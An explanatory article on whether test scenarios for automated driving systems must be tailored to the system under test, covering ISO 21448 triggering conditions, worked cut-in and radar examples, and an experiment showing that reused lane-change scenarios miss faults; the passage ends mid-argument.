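# Must test scenarios for automated driving be tailored to the system under test, and can scenario suites be reused across systems?

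## What are a test scenario, a hazardous scenario and a triggering condition?

An automated driving system is the sensors, software and controls that steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle in place of a human driver. Its developers need to know what mistakes it makes and how often it would make them in ordinary traffic. To find out, engineers do much of their testing in simulators and on test tracks, where they put the system in a prepared traffic situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and record how it drives. The prepared situation is called a scenario, and a set of scenarios used together is a scenario suite. The system under test is the driving system, or the particular version of it, that the engineers want to judge.

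A scenario can expose a serious fault in one system and be uneventful for another, which makes it hard to reuse a suite across vehicles, even though reuse would save a lot of work. The choice of scenarios also depends on the suite's purpose. If engineers are looking for faults, the suite doesn't have to reflect real traffic, as long as it provokes failures. If they want to estimate how often the system fails, they also need to know how often each scenario occurs in real traffic, which is called its exposure.

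### Why developers do not simply drive

The obvious way to measure safety is to put the vehicles on the road and count crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far they would have to drive in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, the confidence C that its true rate lies below some value F follows from C = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. At 95% confidence and for small F, n is roughly 3 divided by F, which here is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take some 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough to show a rate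 below the human one.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has now come within a few million miles of the smaller of those two distances. It reports about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance. That is strong evidence about that fleet in those cities, but Waymo gathered it after release. A developer deciding whether to release a system that has hardly driven cannot use the same method.

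Most miles are also uneventful. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) judged validation by distance economically unacceptable for higher levels of automation and proposed that developers vary the test situations deliberately. For example, engineers can stage a dangerous cut-in and repeat it with a shorter gap instead of waiting for one to happen on the road.

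### One cut-in, from words to numbers

Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail for scenarios, which most of the field has since adopted. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. For example, the vehicle under test drives in the left lane of a two-lane motorway, and a slower car pulls out from the right lane in front of it. Experts can discuss such a description, but simulators cannot run it.

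A logical scenario replaces the verbal description with quantities and gives each a range. In the cut-in, the vehicle under test might travel at 80 to 130 km/h and the other car at 60 to 110 km/h. The gap between them when the other car starts to move over might be 10 to 80 metres, and the lane change might last 2 to 6 seconds. Engineers can add conditions, such as requiring the other car to be slower, and attach a probability distribution to each range to show which values are common on real roads. They need the distributions to estimate a failure rate, but not to look for faults.

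A concrete scenario sets a single value for each quantity, for example 110 km/h, 90 km/h, 25 metres and 3 seconds, so a simulator can run it. With these values the gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, so if the vehicle under test does nothing, it hits the other car after 4.5 seconds. Ten values for each of the four quantities give up to 10,000 concrete scenarios from this one logical scenario, even without rain, a bend or a third vehicle. Much of the research on scenario generation is about choosing among them.

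*1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) also lists a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which sits between the functional and the logical one and describes the scenario in a machine-readable form. The paper sorts the contents of a scenario into six layers: the road, its furniture such as signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as radio links. The cut-in varies only the moving objects, as do many of the methods in the survey.

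The ranges in a logical scenario depend on the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as types of road, speeds and weather. A cut-in at 110 km/h belongs in the suite for a motorway pilot but not in the suite for a slow shuttle bus, unless the test checks that the shuttle won't drive in those conditions. That check matters more when there is no human driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that engineers used to rely on a human operator to stay within the limits, whereas a driverless vehicle has to do so itself and respond safely when a sudden change in conditions takes it outside them.

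A concrete scenario doesn't define what counts as a good result. To turn it into a test case, Menzel and colleagues add the system's expected behaviour and the equipment for running the test. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides a test slightly more finely into a scenario, a metric, a criterion and a reference that supplies the true or ideal result. For the cut-in, the metric could be the smallest distance between the two cars, the criterion that it is at least two metres, and the reference the cars' exact positions from the simulator.

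The scenario fixes the road, the other car and the starting state of the vehicle under test. It does not fix what that vehicle does next, which is what the engineers want to find out. A pass or fail therefore applies only to a particular system in a particular scenario.

### ISO 21448 and its four classes

The field takes its vocabulary for danger from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in June 2022. It complements an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a dead sensor or a software error that makes the vehicle depart from its design. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that work as built but are still not safe enough, for example because the camera cannot make out a pedestrian against low sun or because the designers never thought of a situation. Safety of the intended functionality,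 usually shortened to SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses. The standard applies to driving automation from level 1, simple assistance, to level 5, full automation. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, note that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that a German ordinance accepts compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

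ISO calls the weaknesses functional insufficiencies and recognises two kinds. In an insufficiency of specification, the designers specified the wrong behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a braking level that is inadequate for the scenario. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology, such as an object detector that misses too many obstacles.

An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition occurs. ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" of a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. (The full definition also covers failures to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse by people.) In the cut-in, the triggering condition might be heavy spray around the other car, and the insufficiency a detector that loses cars in spray. The hazardous behaviour is braking too late,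 which leads to a crash only in combination with the surrounding traffic, here the slower car ahead. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the same sequence for a radar-based cruise control whose field of view is too narrow for bends.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes the ISO standard, which calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" if nobody has yet shown that it has this effect. When experts list fog, glare and hidden road signs without establishing how a particular system reacts to them, they are listing potential triggering conditions.

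Hazardous scenarios, in the standard's own wording, are "scenarios causing hazardous behavior". Crossing this property with the question whether the developers know of the scenario gives four classes, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number as the standard does:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
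| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing moves a scenario from unknown to known. To make a hazardous scenario non-hazardous, the developers have to change the system by improving it, restricting where or how it operates, or handing control back to a driver. When they fix the detector that loses cars in spray, the wet cut-in moves from area 2 to area 1, even though the cars in the scenario move exactly as before. Two manufacturers who sort the same thousand scenarios will therefore generally fill in the table differently, and so will one manufacturer before and after a software update.

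Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, also conclude from the standard that a scenario's class depends on how the scenario and the system interact. They found that the standard gives no way to measure the size of the hazardous set. It suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the residual risk and leaves the choice to the user.

Putze and colleagues traced how the terms build on one another and found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. Defining it from those terms would therefore be circular. They propose starting from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. This is close to how most engineers already use the words, and it keeps the focus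 on the system's behaviour.

Estimates of failure rates also depend on the system. In an annex, ISO shows how to turn an acceptable rate of harm, A, into an amount of testing. The formula is A = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃, where R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, P₁ the chance that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm, P₂ the chance that nobody averts the harm, and P₃ the chance that the harm is as severe as the one being considered. Suppose society accepts one such harm in 100 million hours and each of the three chances is one in ten. Then the hazardous behaviour may occur once in 100,000 hours, and about 300,000 hours of driving without it would be enough to show this at 95% confidence. Showing the acceptable rate of harm directly would take 300 million hours.

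The saving depends entirely on the three chances, which ISO's example takes as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that we cannot assume these chances are the same for every system. Even the exposure depends on the vehicle, since one that uses motorways more will be behind trucks more often. Putze and colleagues also criticise the example for not summing over all the hazardous behaviours that can lead to the same harm.

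The 2022 edition is still in force, but ISO marks it as due for revision. On 3 July 2026, the project for the second edition reached the stage at which ISO begins to study a working draft. The draft's published scope is unchanged, but the new text could still change the definitions.

### Danger in the traffic, or in the system

Under ISO 21448, a scenario can be called hazardous only in relation to a particular system. Scenario collections, however, are often built without reference to one. Schütt and colleagues describe methods that pick scenarios out of recordings of human driving, and others that start from accident databases, which contain only situations already selected as critical. In one project, researchers derived typical pre-crash situations between two-wheelers and cars from a catalogue of 216 accidents. Such scenarios are labelled critical based on the traffic alone, before any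 automated system has driven through them. European Union rules that took effect in August 2022 likewise include a minimum set of traffic scenarios for any system whose operational design domain they fit.

Some scenarios are dangerous almost entirely because of the traffic. If the other car in the cut-in pulls out only 5 metres ahead and 50 km/h slower, even a vehicle that immediately brakes at the physical limit closes more than 10 metres before it matches the other car's speed, so every system that stays in its lane will crash. In the cut-in at 25 metres and 20 km/h, there is more room. A system that reacts only when the lane change is complete, after 3 seconds, can still avoid a crash with mild braking. One that reacts after 4 seconds has to brake hard, and one that has not reacted after 4.5 seconds hits the other car. Whether this scenario is hazardous depends on the system's detector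 and planner, and no accident database contains that information.

Most scenarios in a real suite lie somewhere between those two cut-ins. One suite can serve many vehicles if most of its scenarios are like the 5-metre case, although a scenario that no system can pass is a poor test of any of them. If most are like the 25-metre case, the suite's builders need to know something about the system under test.

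## Why is the same scenario dangerous for one system and harmless for another?

A triggering condition can lead to harm when it activates a weakness in the system's sensing, planning or control and the system then reacts wrongly. Two systems can differ in both the weakness and the reaction, even when the road and the other cars are the same.

### A slow truck on a bend

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* describes this chain for a cruise control that uses radar to keep its distance. The insufficiency is the radar's field of view, which is too narrow for bends. On a straight road, a slower vehicle ahead is in the middle of the beam, and the system brakes in time. On a bend, the slower vehicle is off to one side, so the radar detects it only at short range. The system brakes too late and hits it from behind. The slower vehicle on the bend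 is the triggering condition, and the late braking is the hazardous behaviour.

A difference in sensors can make the same scenario dangerous for one car and harmless for another. Suppose two cars have radars that reach 200 metres, but one radar covers 4 degrees to either side of straight ahead and the other covers 10. On a bend of radius r, a vehicle s metres further along the lane appears s/(2r) radians to the side. At a radius of 720 metres, the narrow radar therefore detects a truck only from about 100 metres, while the wide one detects it at the full 200. If the cars are travelling at 130 km/h and the truck at 30 km/h, and both systems take one second to react and then brake at 4 m/s², they need a gap of 124 metres to slow to the truck's speed without hitting it. Only the car with the narrow radar hits the truck. On a straight road, both radars detect the truck at 200 metres and both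 cars slow down in time.

Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, add that a system may select the wrong vehicle to follow on a bend. They note that Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for car safety, ran its emergency-braking tests on straight roads, whereas the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires tests on different road geometries. A cruise control with the narrow radar could pass every straight-road test. Some manufacturers' manuals tell drivers not to use such systems on winding roads, which excludes the scenario from the operational design domain but does not fix the weakness.

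The weakness can also lie in how a system responds to what its sensors detect. If the specification of the following distance is incomplete, a cruise control can drive too close to a car that it has detected perfectly. Braking may also be limited. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) reports a test on a real car with the cruise-control algorithm of Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers changed only the cap on braking and let the car approach another that had stopped at a red light. The controller cannot reduce its requested speed faster than the cap allows, so the car may be unable to stop where a human driver could still brake hard enough.

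A system's wrong reaction does harm only in certain traffic situations. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a dissertation written with Volkswagen, describes a car approaching a gantry over the road. A flawed classifier labels the gantry as a wall, and the car brakes for no reason. A car following closely then hits it from behind, but on an empty road the braking does no harm. Radars are prone to this error because their small vertical opening angle makes it hard to tell how high an object is. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a driving campaign by comma.ai, the company behind Openpilot, in which overhead structures set off two of ten automatic emergency brakings without driver intervention.

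The duration of an error matters too. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, observe that a detector can miss a stopped car in a single frame without danger, because the vehicle can brake slightly harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing the car as the vehicle approaches, braking can no longer make up for the error. They therefore define dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time for which an obstacle goes undetected. How long an obstacle can safely go undetected depends on the vehicle's reactions and brakes, as a worked example of a cut-in shows.

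### One cut-in, three systems

Suppose a slower vehicle moves into the lane at a distance d ahead of the vehicle under test, and the difference in speed is v. During the system's reaction time t, the gap shrinks by v·t. When the system then brakes at a deceleration a, the gap shrinks by another v²/(2a) before the speeds match. The two vehicles collide if

d < v·t + v²/(2a).

The formula assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed and that the system stays in its lane and reaches full braking at once. System P reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². System Q reacts in 1.0 second and brakes at 8 m/s². System R has P's reaction time and Q's brakes. Each system needs at least the following gap:

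| Difference in speed | P (0.3 s, 4 m/s²) | Q (1.0 s, 8 m/s²) | R (0.3 s, 8 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.6 m | 6.6 m | 3.1 m |
| 11.2 m/s | 19.0 m | 19.0 m | 11.2 m |
| 15 m/s | 32.6 m | 29.1 m | 18.6 m |

Suppose system P reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², while system Q reacts in 1 second and brakes at 8 m/s². If a slower vehicle cuts in 5.5 metres ahead at a speed difference v of 5 m/s, Q collides and P does not. At 31 metres and 15 m/s, P collides and Q does not. The distance a system closes while reacting grows in proportion to v, and its braking distance grows with the square of v, so quick reactions matter most when the speed difference is small and strong brakes matter most when it is large. P and Q need the same gap to avoid a collision when 0.3v + v²/8 = v + v²/16, which gives v = 11.2 m/s, or about 40 km/h.

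R needs a shorter gap than P and Q at every difference in speed, so any cut-in that breaks R also breaks P and Q. R survives both of the cut-ins where P and Q have different outcomes. In general, if one system copes at least as well as another throughout a logical scenario, the scenarios that are hazardous for it are a subset of those that are hazardous for the other. Many scenarios that break the weaker system will be uneventful for the better one. If each system is better somewhere, their hazardous sets overlap only partly, and a suite built from one system's failures will miss some of the other's.

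The size of the overlap depends on the ranges in the logical scenario. If v varies evenly from 0 to 20 m/s and d from 0 to 60 metres, P collides in 33% of the cut-ins, Q in 31%, and both in 29%. This overlap is a weaker argument for sharing one suite than it looks, because 19% of the cut-ins are so tight that R collides too. Among the cut-ins where R avoids a collision, a quarter of P's collisions are harmless for Q.

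Which of the two systems is safer depends on where people drive them, because the mix of cut-ins they meet can differ from place to place. If real cut-ins are spread evenly over speed differences below 10 m/s, Q collides in 25% more of them than P. If the speed differences lie between 15 and 20 m/s, P collides in 19% more of them than Q.

The example also shows why the same perception error can cause a collision for one system but not for another. At 15 m/s and 31 metres, both Q and R are safe. If their detectors miss the other car for an extra half second, Q needs 36.6 metres and collides, while R needs 26.1 metres and does not.

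Real systems differ in far more than two numbers, and one is rarely better in every respect. If R had a detector that loses cars in spray, a wet cut-in could cause R to fail but not P, and the sets would no longer be nested.

### How engineers find triggering conditions

Most searches for dangerous scenarios start from a list. Scholtes and Eckstein compiled one for radar from research literature, driving campaigns, car manuals and standards. They sorted the entries by the six layers of scenario description, which describe the world without reference to any particular system. They added a separate "sensor level" for the properties of the system under test, such as the radar's range, opening angle, mounting position and latency. They argue that engineers need both the layers and the sensor level to derive test cases. The layers can be the same for every vehicle, but the sensor level has to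 be filled in for each system.

Experts then work through the list with one function in mind. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) does this for the emergency brake of SPIDER, a test robot with four lidars (laser scanners). The paper's formula for the safe distance to a stationary object resembles the one for the cut-in, with the added worst-case assumption that the robot accelerates while it reacts. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 metres.

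The experts then asked how each condition affects this calculation. Heavy snow may shorten the lidars' range until the robot detects an obstacle too late. Heavy fog may produce false detections, so that the robot brakes for nothing. Heavy rain makes the road slippery, so the robot needs more than the 40 metres. If rain halved the braking, the distance would rise to about 65 metres. These entries are judgements that testing still has to confirm, and they apply to a robot with lidars only. The researchers suggest adding radar to cope with snow, and a robot that already had radar would need a different table.

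Zhu ran workshops with experts on automated driving. They split a scenario into phases, worked out which manoeuvres would be dangerous in each, and looked for conditions that could cause them. Zhu records each condition together with the function that fails first. For example, if a plastic bag blows over the road and the car brakes hard, she lists sensing, because a planner that knew the object was a bag would probably not have braked. She also warns against simply merging the findings of the earlier studies she reviewed into a list for one automated driving system, because those studies deal with different systems at different levels of automation.

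She also reconstructs scenarios from disengagements, the moments in test drives when a person takes over from the automated system. Accident records mostly involve human drivers, so they can leave out situations that are trivial for people but not for a machine.

Experts also overlook things. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues at Bosch, 2023) presents a procedure that directs experts to the recordings they cannot yet explain. It starts from a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities at each node. Two experts drew the first network for a detector that used data from four roof-mounted lidars. They assumed that the detector misses objects more often when the objects are hidden or cut off at the edge of the view, or when reflections interfere. The researchers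 estimated the probabilities from 80% of the data, then searched the remaining 20% for scenes whose outcomes were too improbable under the network at a significance level of 5%. On average, this left 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to inspect by eye.

In one such batch, flagged because of missed objects, the experts suspected a new triggering condition in 33 scenes and found none in 29. They named dense traffic 20 times. The researchers then added the candidates to the network and counted the unexplained scenes again. Adding traffic density reduced the count by 24.5% for missed objects and by 49.5% for hidden ones, and the experts accepted it as a triggering condition. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving raised the count by 29%, and the experts rejected it. They drew no conclusion about the difference between motorway and city, because 199,645 data points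 came from motorways and only 863 from cities.

The result links missed objects to dense traffic for one detector, but Adee and colleagues concede that a third factor could cause both. The procedure also covers only the detector's output, so it doesn't show whether the vehicle would behave dangerously.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* describes how engineers can use simulation to confirm a potential triggering condition. They first run the function without the condition to record its nominal performance, then add the condition as a set of numerical limits. Heavy snow, for example, means visibility of at most 500 metres, light between 1 and 2,000 lux, and road friction reduced to 0.8 of its normal value. Night means light below 1 lux, and where two limits conflict, the stricter one applies. If a safety metric such as the time to collision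 leaves its tolerable range, the condition counts as a triggering condition for that function, and further runs show at which values the effect begins. The paper reports no test results. The method depends on accurate simulated sensors, and Expósito Jiménez and colleagues note that realistic sensor models are very hard to build.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents for part of the search. The agents generate rare situations in the Unity 3D engine, and the framework maps each one to a triggering condition, such as an occlusion, clutter or a narrow passage, and to the functional gap it exposes. The scenario file and the measured results serve as evidence for a safety case. The framework describes scenes by the positions of objects on a grid of symbols rather than by rendered images, so it suits conditions like a narrow passage better than conditions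 like glare.

### What a sensor type shares and what belongs to one design

Some conditions trouble nearly every vehicle, and others trouble all vehicles with a certain kind of sensor. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate conditions that change a system's input from those that change how much harm a wrong reaction does. The colour of an obstacle is the first kind, because it changes a camera's image. A slippery road is the second kind, because it lengthens any vehicle's braking distance, so heavy rain belongs in almost every suite. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) lists direct sunlight as an inherent limit of cameras and "ghosts", objects that are not there, as an inherent limit of radar. Zhu notes that sun glare can make a system that relies on cameras disengage without affecting one that relies on lidar.

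Engineers can therefore reuse a list of conditions that affect a type of sensor for any vehicle with that sensor, but only as a list of candidates, because whether a condition is hazardous still depends on the design. A second type of sensor may compensate. Scholtes and Eckstein note that a radar mounted too high can miss flat objects, while one mounted too low picks up interfering reflections from the road. The software also matters. According to Zhu, a sticker on a traffic sign is irrelevant to a system that takes its signs from a map, but becomes a possible triggering condition once a new release reads signs by camera.

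Some triggering conditions cannot be derived from the sensor type. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a test of emergency braking in which a dummy crossed in front of cars driving at 25 miles per hour under three levels of street lighting. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025) reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. According to Streetsblog's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025), the Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy every time it wore the strips, whatever the lighting, and the Honda also hit it every time it wore the jacket.

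The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) found a similar spread with four other models. Engineers drove a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3 at 40 km/h towards a crossing dummy. By day, certified high-visibility clothing did no harm and sometimes helped. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. Both tests cover only a few models, and these are assistance systems with a driver at the wheel. But each car faced the same scene, including the dummy's clothes. Because these clothes are designed to make people easier for human drivers to see, a collection of critical scenarios from human accidents would be unlikely to identify them as a danger.

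Engineers who know a vehicle's weak spots in advance can build scenarios around them. Ponn, Lanz and Diermeyer (2020) do this by generating road layouts in *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*. They argue that efficient scenario selection has to be specific to the system because vehicles carry different sensor sets. Their method starts from a three-dimensional grid around the vehicle that gives, for each point, the probability that the vehicle's sensors detect another car there. The A* search algorithm then finds the path on which a car could come closer while remaining as hard to detect as possible.

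The algorithm finds the path with the smallest weighted length. Each metre is weighted by (k + P)/(k + 1), where P is the probability of detection at that point and k is a constant that the engineers choose. A metre where detection is certain has a weight of 1. At k = 0.25, a metre in a blind spot has a weight of only 0.2, so a detour through blind spots can have a smaller weighted length than a direct path. With the start 300 metres ahead of the vehicle and 20 metres to the side, the path was 308 metres long at k = 0.5 and 344 metres at k = 0.1, because a smaller k favours longer routes with a lower chance of detection.

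A second step converts this relative path into a road. The vehicle under test drives at 130 km/h and approaches a car doing 80 km/h, and the algorithm bends the road so that the slower car follows the hard-to-detect path as seen from the vehicle under test. The search is limited to roads that meet the German design rules for motorways, including a minimum curve radius of 720 metres. In one generated scenario, the vehicle under test covers 508 metres in 14 seconds. For a short stretch, the slower car was outside any road that the rules would allow. In good weather, the overlapping sensors in the example also detected it almost with certainty over much of its path.

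The method requires a model of the sensors but no simulation of the whole driving system. Ponn and colleagues consider this an advantage for the technical services that certify vehicles, which may not have the manufacturer's simulation models. They did not run a driving system on the generated roads, so the triggering conditions on them are only potential. The method would generate different roads for a vehicle with a different sensor set.

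## What did the lane-change experiment show about re-using scenarios?

If a vehicle's sensors, planner and brakes determine which scenarios are dangerous for it, a scenario that tests one version well may test the next one badly. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020) demonstrated this with three versions of the same lane-change system in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*. They argued against the common practices of replaying traffic situations recorded by test cars and running a test catalogue, a fixed list of concrete scenarios, on every new system or version.

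### When the updated system stays in its lane

The opening example is a motorway pilot that drives behind another car and changes lanes into a gap between two cars in the next lane. The test checks whether it keeps a sufficient safety distance. The system moves into a gap that is too small, so the engineers correct the fault and run the same scenario again. The new version rejects the gap as too small and stays in its lane. It violates no safety distance, but the engineers learn nothing about the distance it keeps when it does change lanes. It may still cut in too closely at other speeds or into other gaps.

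Hauer and colleagues define a "good" test case as one that can reveal potentially faulty behaviour. They use a safe operating envelope, the space in which the system may drive freely, bounded by the lane markings and the safety distances to other cars. In a good test, a correct system comes close to the edge of the envelope and a faulty one crosses it. They had already used this definition in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The definition says "potentially" because a system without faults also needs good tests. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021) point out in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme* that no good test could exist for such a system if a good test had to find an actual fault.

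A concrete scenario can fall short of this definition in two ways. It may have the wrong form, as when the vehicle is supposed to change lanes and doesn't, or it may have the right form but be too easy, for example because the nearest car is several hundred metres away. The opening example illustrates the first problem, and the experiment illustrates the second.

### Three versions and 400 runs each

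Hauer and colleagues reduced the traffic to one other car, which drives in the lane that the vehicle under test is meant to enter. Their logical scenario has five open values. The two cars' target speeds each range from 80 to 130 km/h. The other car starts up to 500 metres ahead and sets off up to 5 seconds into the scenario. Once both cars have reached their speeds, up to 5 seconds pass before the request to change lanes. Together, these ranges can place the other car almost anywhere relative to the vehicle under test when the request comes.

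The driving system follows a published design for automated lane changes. It predicts the other car's position over the next few seconds, then plans a path that keeps a certain distance from that car and changes speed as little as possible. Controllers then work the pedals and steering wheel of a sports car in CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator. The researchers left out the sensors, so the planner receives exact positions from the simulator, and they replaced the part that decides whether to change lanes with a timer.

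The three versions differ in two settings:

- System A plans a time gap of 0.5 seconds, which means that it leaves the distance the other car covers in that time. Behind a car doing 80 km/h, this is 11 metres.
- System B plans a time gap of 1.2 seconds, or 27 metres at the same speed. The researchers chose this value by experiment to remove A's fault.
- System C is B with a weaker speed controller, which follows the planned speed more slowly. An engineer might make this change to give passengers a smoother ride.

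The researchers used search-based generation to search the logical scenario for each system's worst case. In this method, a program runs the system repeatedly and chooses new scenarios based on how the system behaved in earlier ones. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a group of scenarios, favours those with the best scores, and combines and alters them to produce the next group. Each search ran the system through 20 groups of 20 scenarios, or 400 in total. The researchers repeated the searches to check that the results did not depend on chance.

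The score, or fitness function, measures how close the system comes to breaking the safety distance. It is the smallest difference between the actual distance and the required safety distance at any moment of the lane change, so a score of −3 means that the vehicle was 3 metres too close at the worst moment. The search looks for the lowest score. The safety distance comes from a mathematical version of the rules in the Vienna convention on road traffic. Subtracting it is necessary because a short distance can be safe in slow traffic, so a search for the smallest distance alone could end up with harmless scenarios.

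The score also steers the search towards scenarios in which the vehicle changes lanes behind the other car. A scenario without a lane change gets an infinitely bad score. If the vehicle changes lanes in front of the other car, the score is the distance between the two, so the search moves towards scenarios with a smaller distance.

In the worst scenario for system A, the vehicle changes lanes behind a slower car and stays too close to it for about four seconds, at worst by 14 metres. The longer time gap cured this, and the worst scenario found for B left 2.8 metres to spare. C came up to 4.2 metres too close despite the longer gap, because its weaker controller did not reduce the speed quickly enough. The researchers then ran each system through the worst scenarios of the other two. These are the scores in metres:

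| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst scenario for A** | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| **Worst scenario for B** | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| **Worst scenario for C** | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

### What the table proves

Each system scored lowest in the scenario the search found for it. Engineers who tested A only in the scenarios found for B and C would see it keep 2.6 and 20.2 metres to spare, and would pass it even though it can come 14 metres too close.

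The rows suggest that this is because the other two scenarios barely test the planner's time gap. Lengthening the gap from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds changes the score by almost 20 metres in A's scenario, but by only 0.2 and 0.3 metres in the other two. Those two therefore cannot reveal that the gap is too short. In ISO 21448 terms, they lack the triggering condition for A's weakness.

C's fault, by contrast, appears in all three scenarios. So of the table's four re-used tests of a system with a known fault, two found the fault and two missed it. This refutes the claim that a good concrete scenario stays good for every version, but four runs from one logical scenario are not enough to estimate how often re-use fails.

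Even where re-use gave the right verdict, it made the systems look better than they were. In scenario A, C's violation was 3.1 metres instead of 4.2, and B's margin was twice what it was in B's own worst case. This matters little for finding out whether a system has a fault, but more for using the margin as evidence of safety.

Hauer and colleagues present their result as a problem for regression testing, in which engineers re-run old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. The counterexample holds, but it is less typical of everyday regression testing than this framing suggests. They made B from A and C from B, so a regression test would have run A's scenario on B and then the scenarios of A and B on C. All three runs gave the right verdict, with B passing and C failing twice. The two misses come from testing the oldest version with scenarios made for later ones, which developers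 rarely do. A team could still meet the same problem by changing the settings in the opposite order. If it started with a cautious gap of 1.2 seconds and shortened it to 0.5 because the car hesitated too long, its old scenarios would miss the new fault.

Hauer and colleagues' results contradict their claim that if the best scenario for another system misses a fault, lower-quality scenarios will miss it too. A's scenario is a weaker test of B than B's own, scoring 5.6 against 2.8, yet it is the only one of the three that exposes A's fault. The researchers re-used only one of the 400 scenarios that each search produced. A varied selection of B's 400 might have caught A's fault. The experiment did not test this, although real suites contain many scenarios of each type.

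The experiment also covers only one manoeuvre and three settings of one design. It has no sensors, so it cannot include weaknesses in perception. The search was sparse, because a regular grid of 400 points over five quantities would have only about three values for each. Hauer and colleagues accordingly call B only "seemingly" safe.

They expect re-use to work even less well between systems from different manufacturers, which differ by more than two settings. In busier scenarios, they expect many re-used tests to no longer create the intended situation, because each system starts its lane change at a different moment. Both expectations are plausible, but this experiment tested neither, so separately designed systems need their own experiments.

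Developers re-use recorded scenarios even when they know that danger depends on the system. Song, Engström and Runeson (2023), in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, interviewed 13 practitioners from seven companies in Sweden. One of them, who works on sensors at a large vehicle manufacturer, said that every company has its own sensors and its own strategies for avoiding hazards. Song and colleagues conclude that one organisation's critical scenarios may not apply to another's system, even if the two systems do the same job. The same interviewee said that a major part of the team's testing after every software change consists of recreating recorded drives in simulation. The two statements are compatible, since successive versions of one system usually have more in common than two companies' systems. But Hauer and colleagues object to re-using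 scenarios both across versions and across companies.

### Is replaying a drive the same as testing at random?

In their 2021 article, Pretschner and colleagues used the counterexample to argue more generally against using recorded drives directly as tests, an idea that industry, research consortia and certification bodies were discussing at the time. They concluded that replaying a drive is no better than testing at random, at least for anyone who has to justify the choice of tests.

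The argument starts from the idea that one test can be better than another only given a hypothesis about faults. Programmers test division with values near zero, lists when they are empty, and numbers at the largest value the computer can store because they expect faults there. Without such an expectation, every input in a class is equally likely to reveal a fault, so a tester might as well pick one at random.

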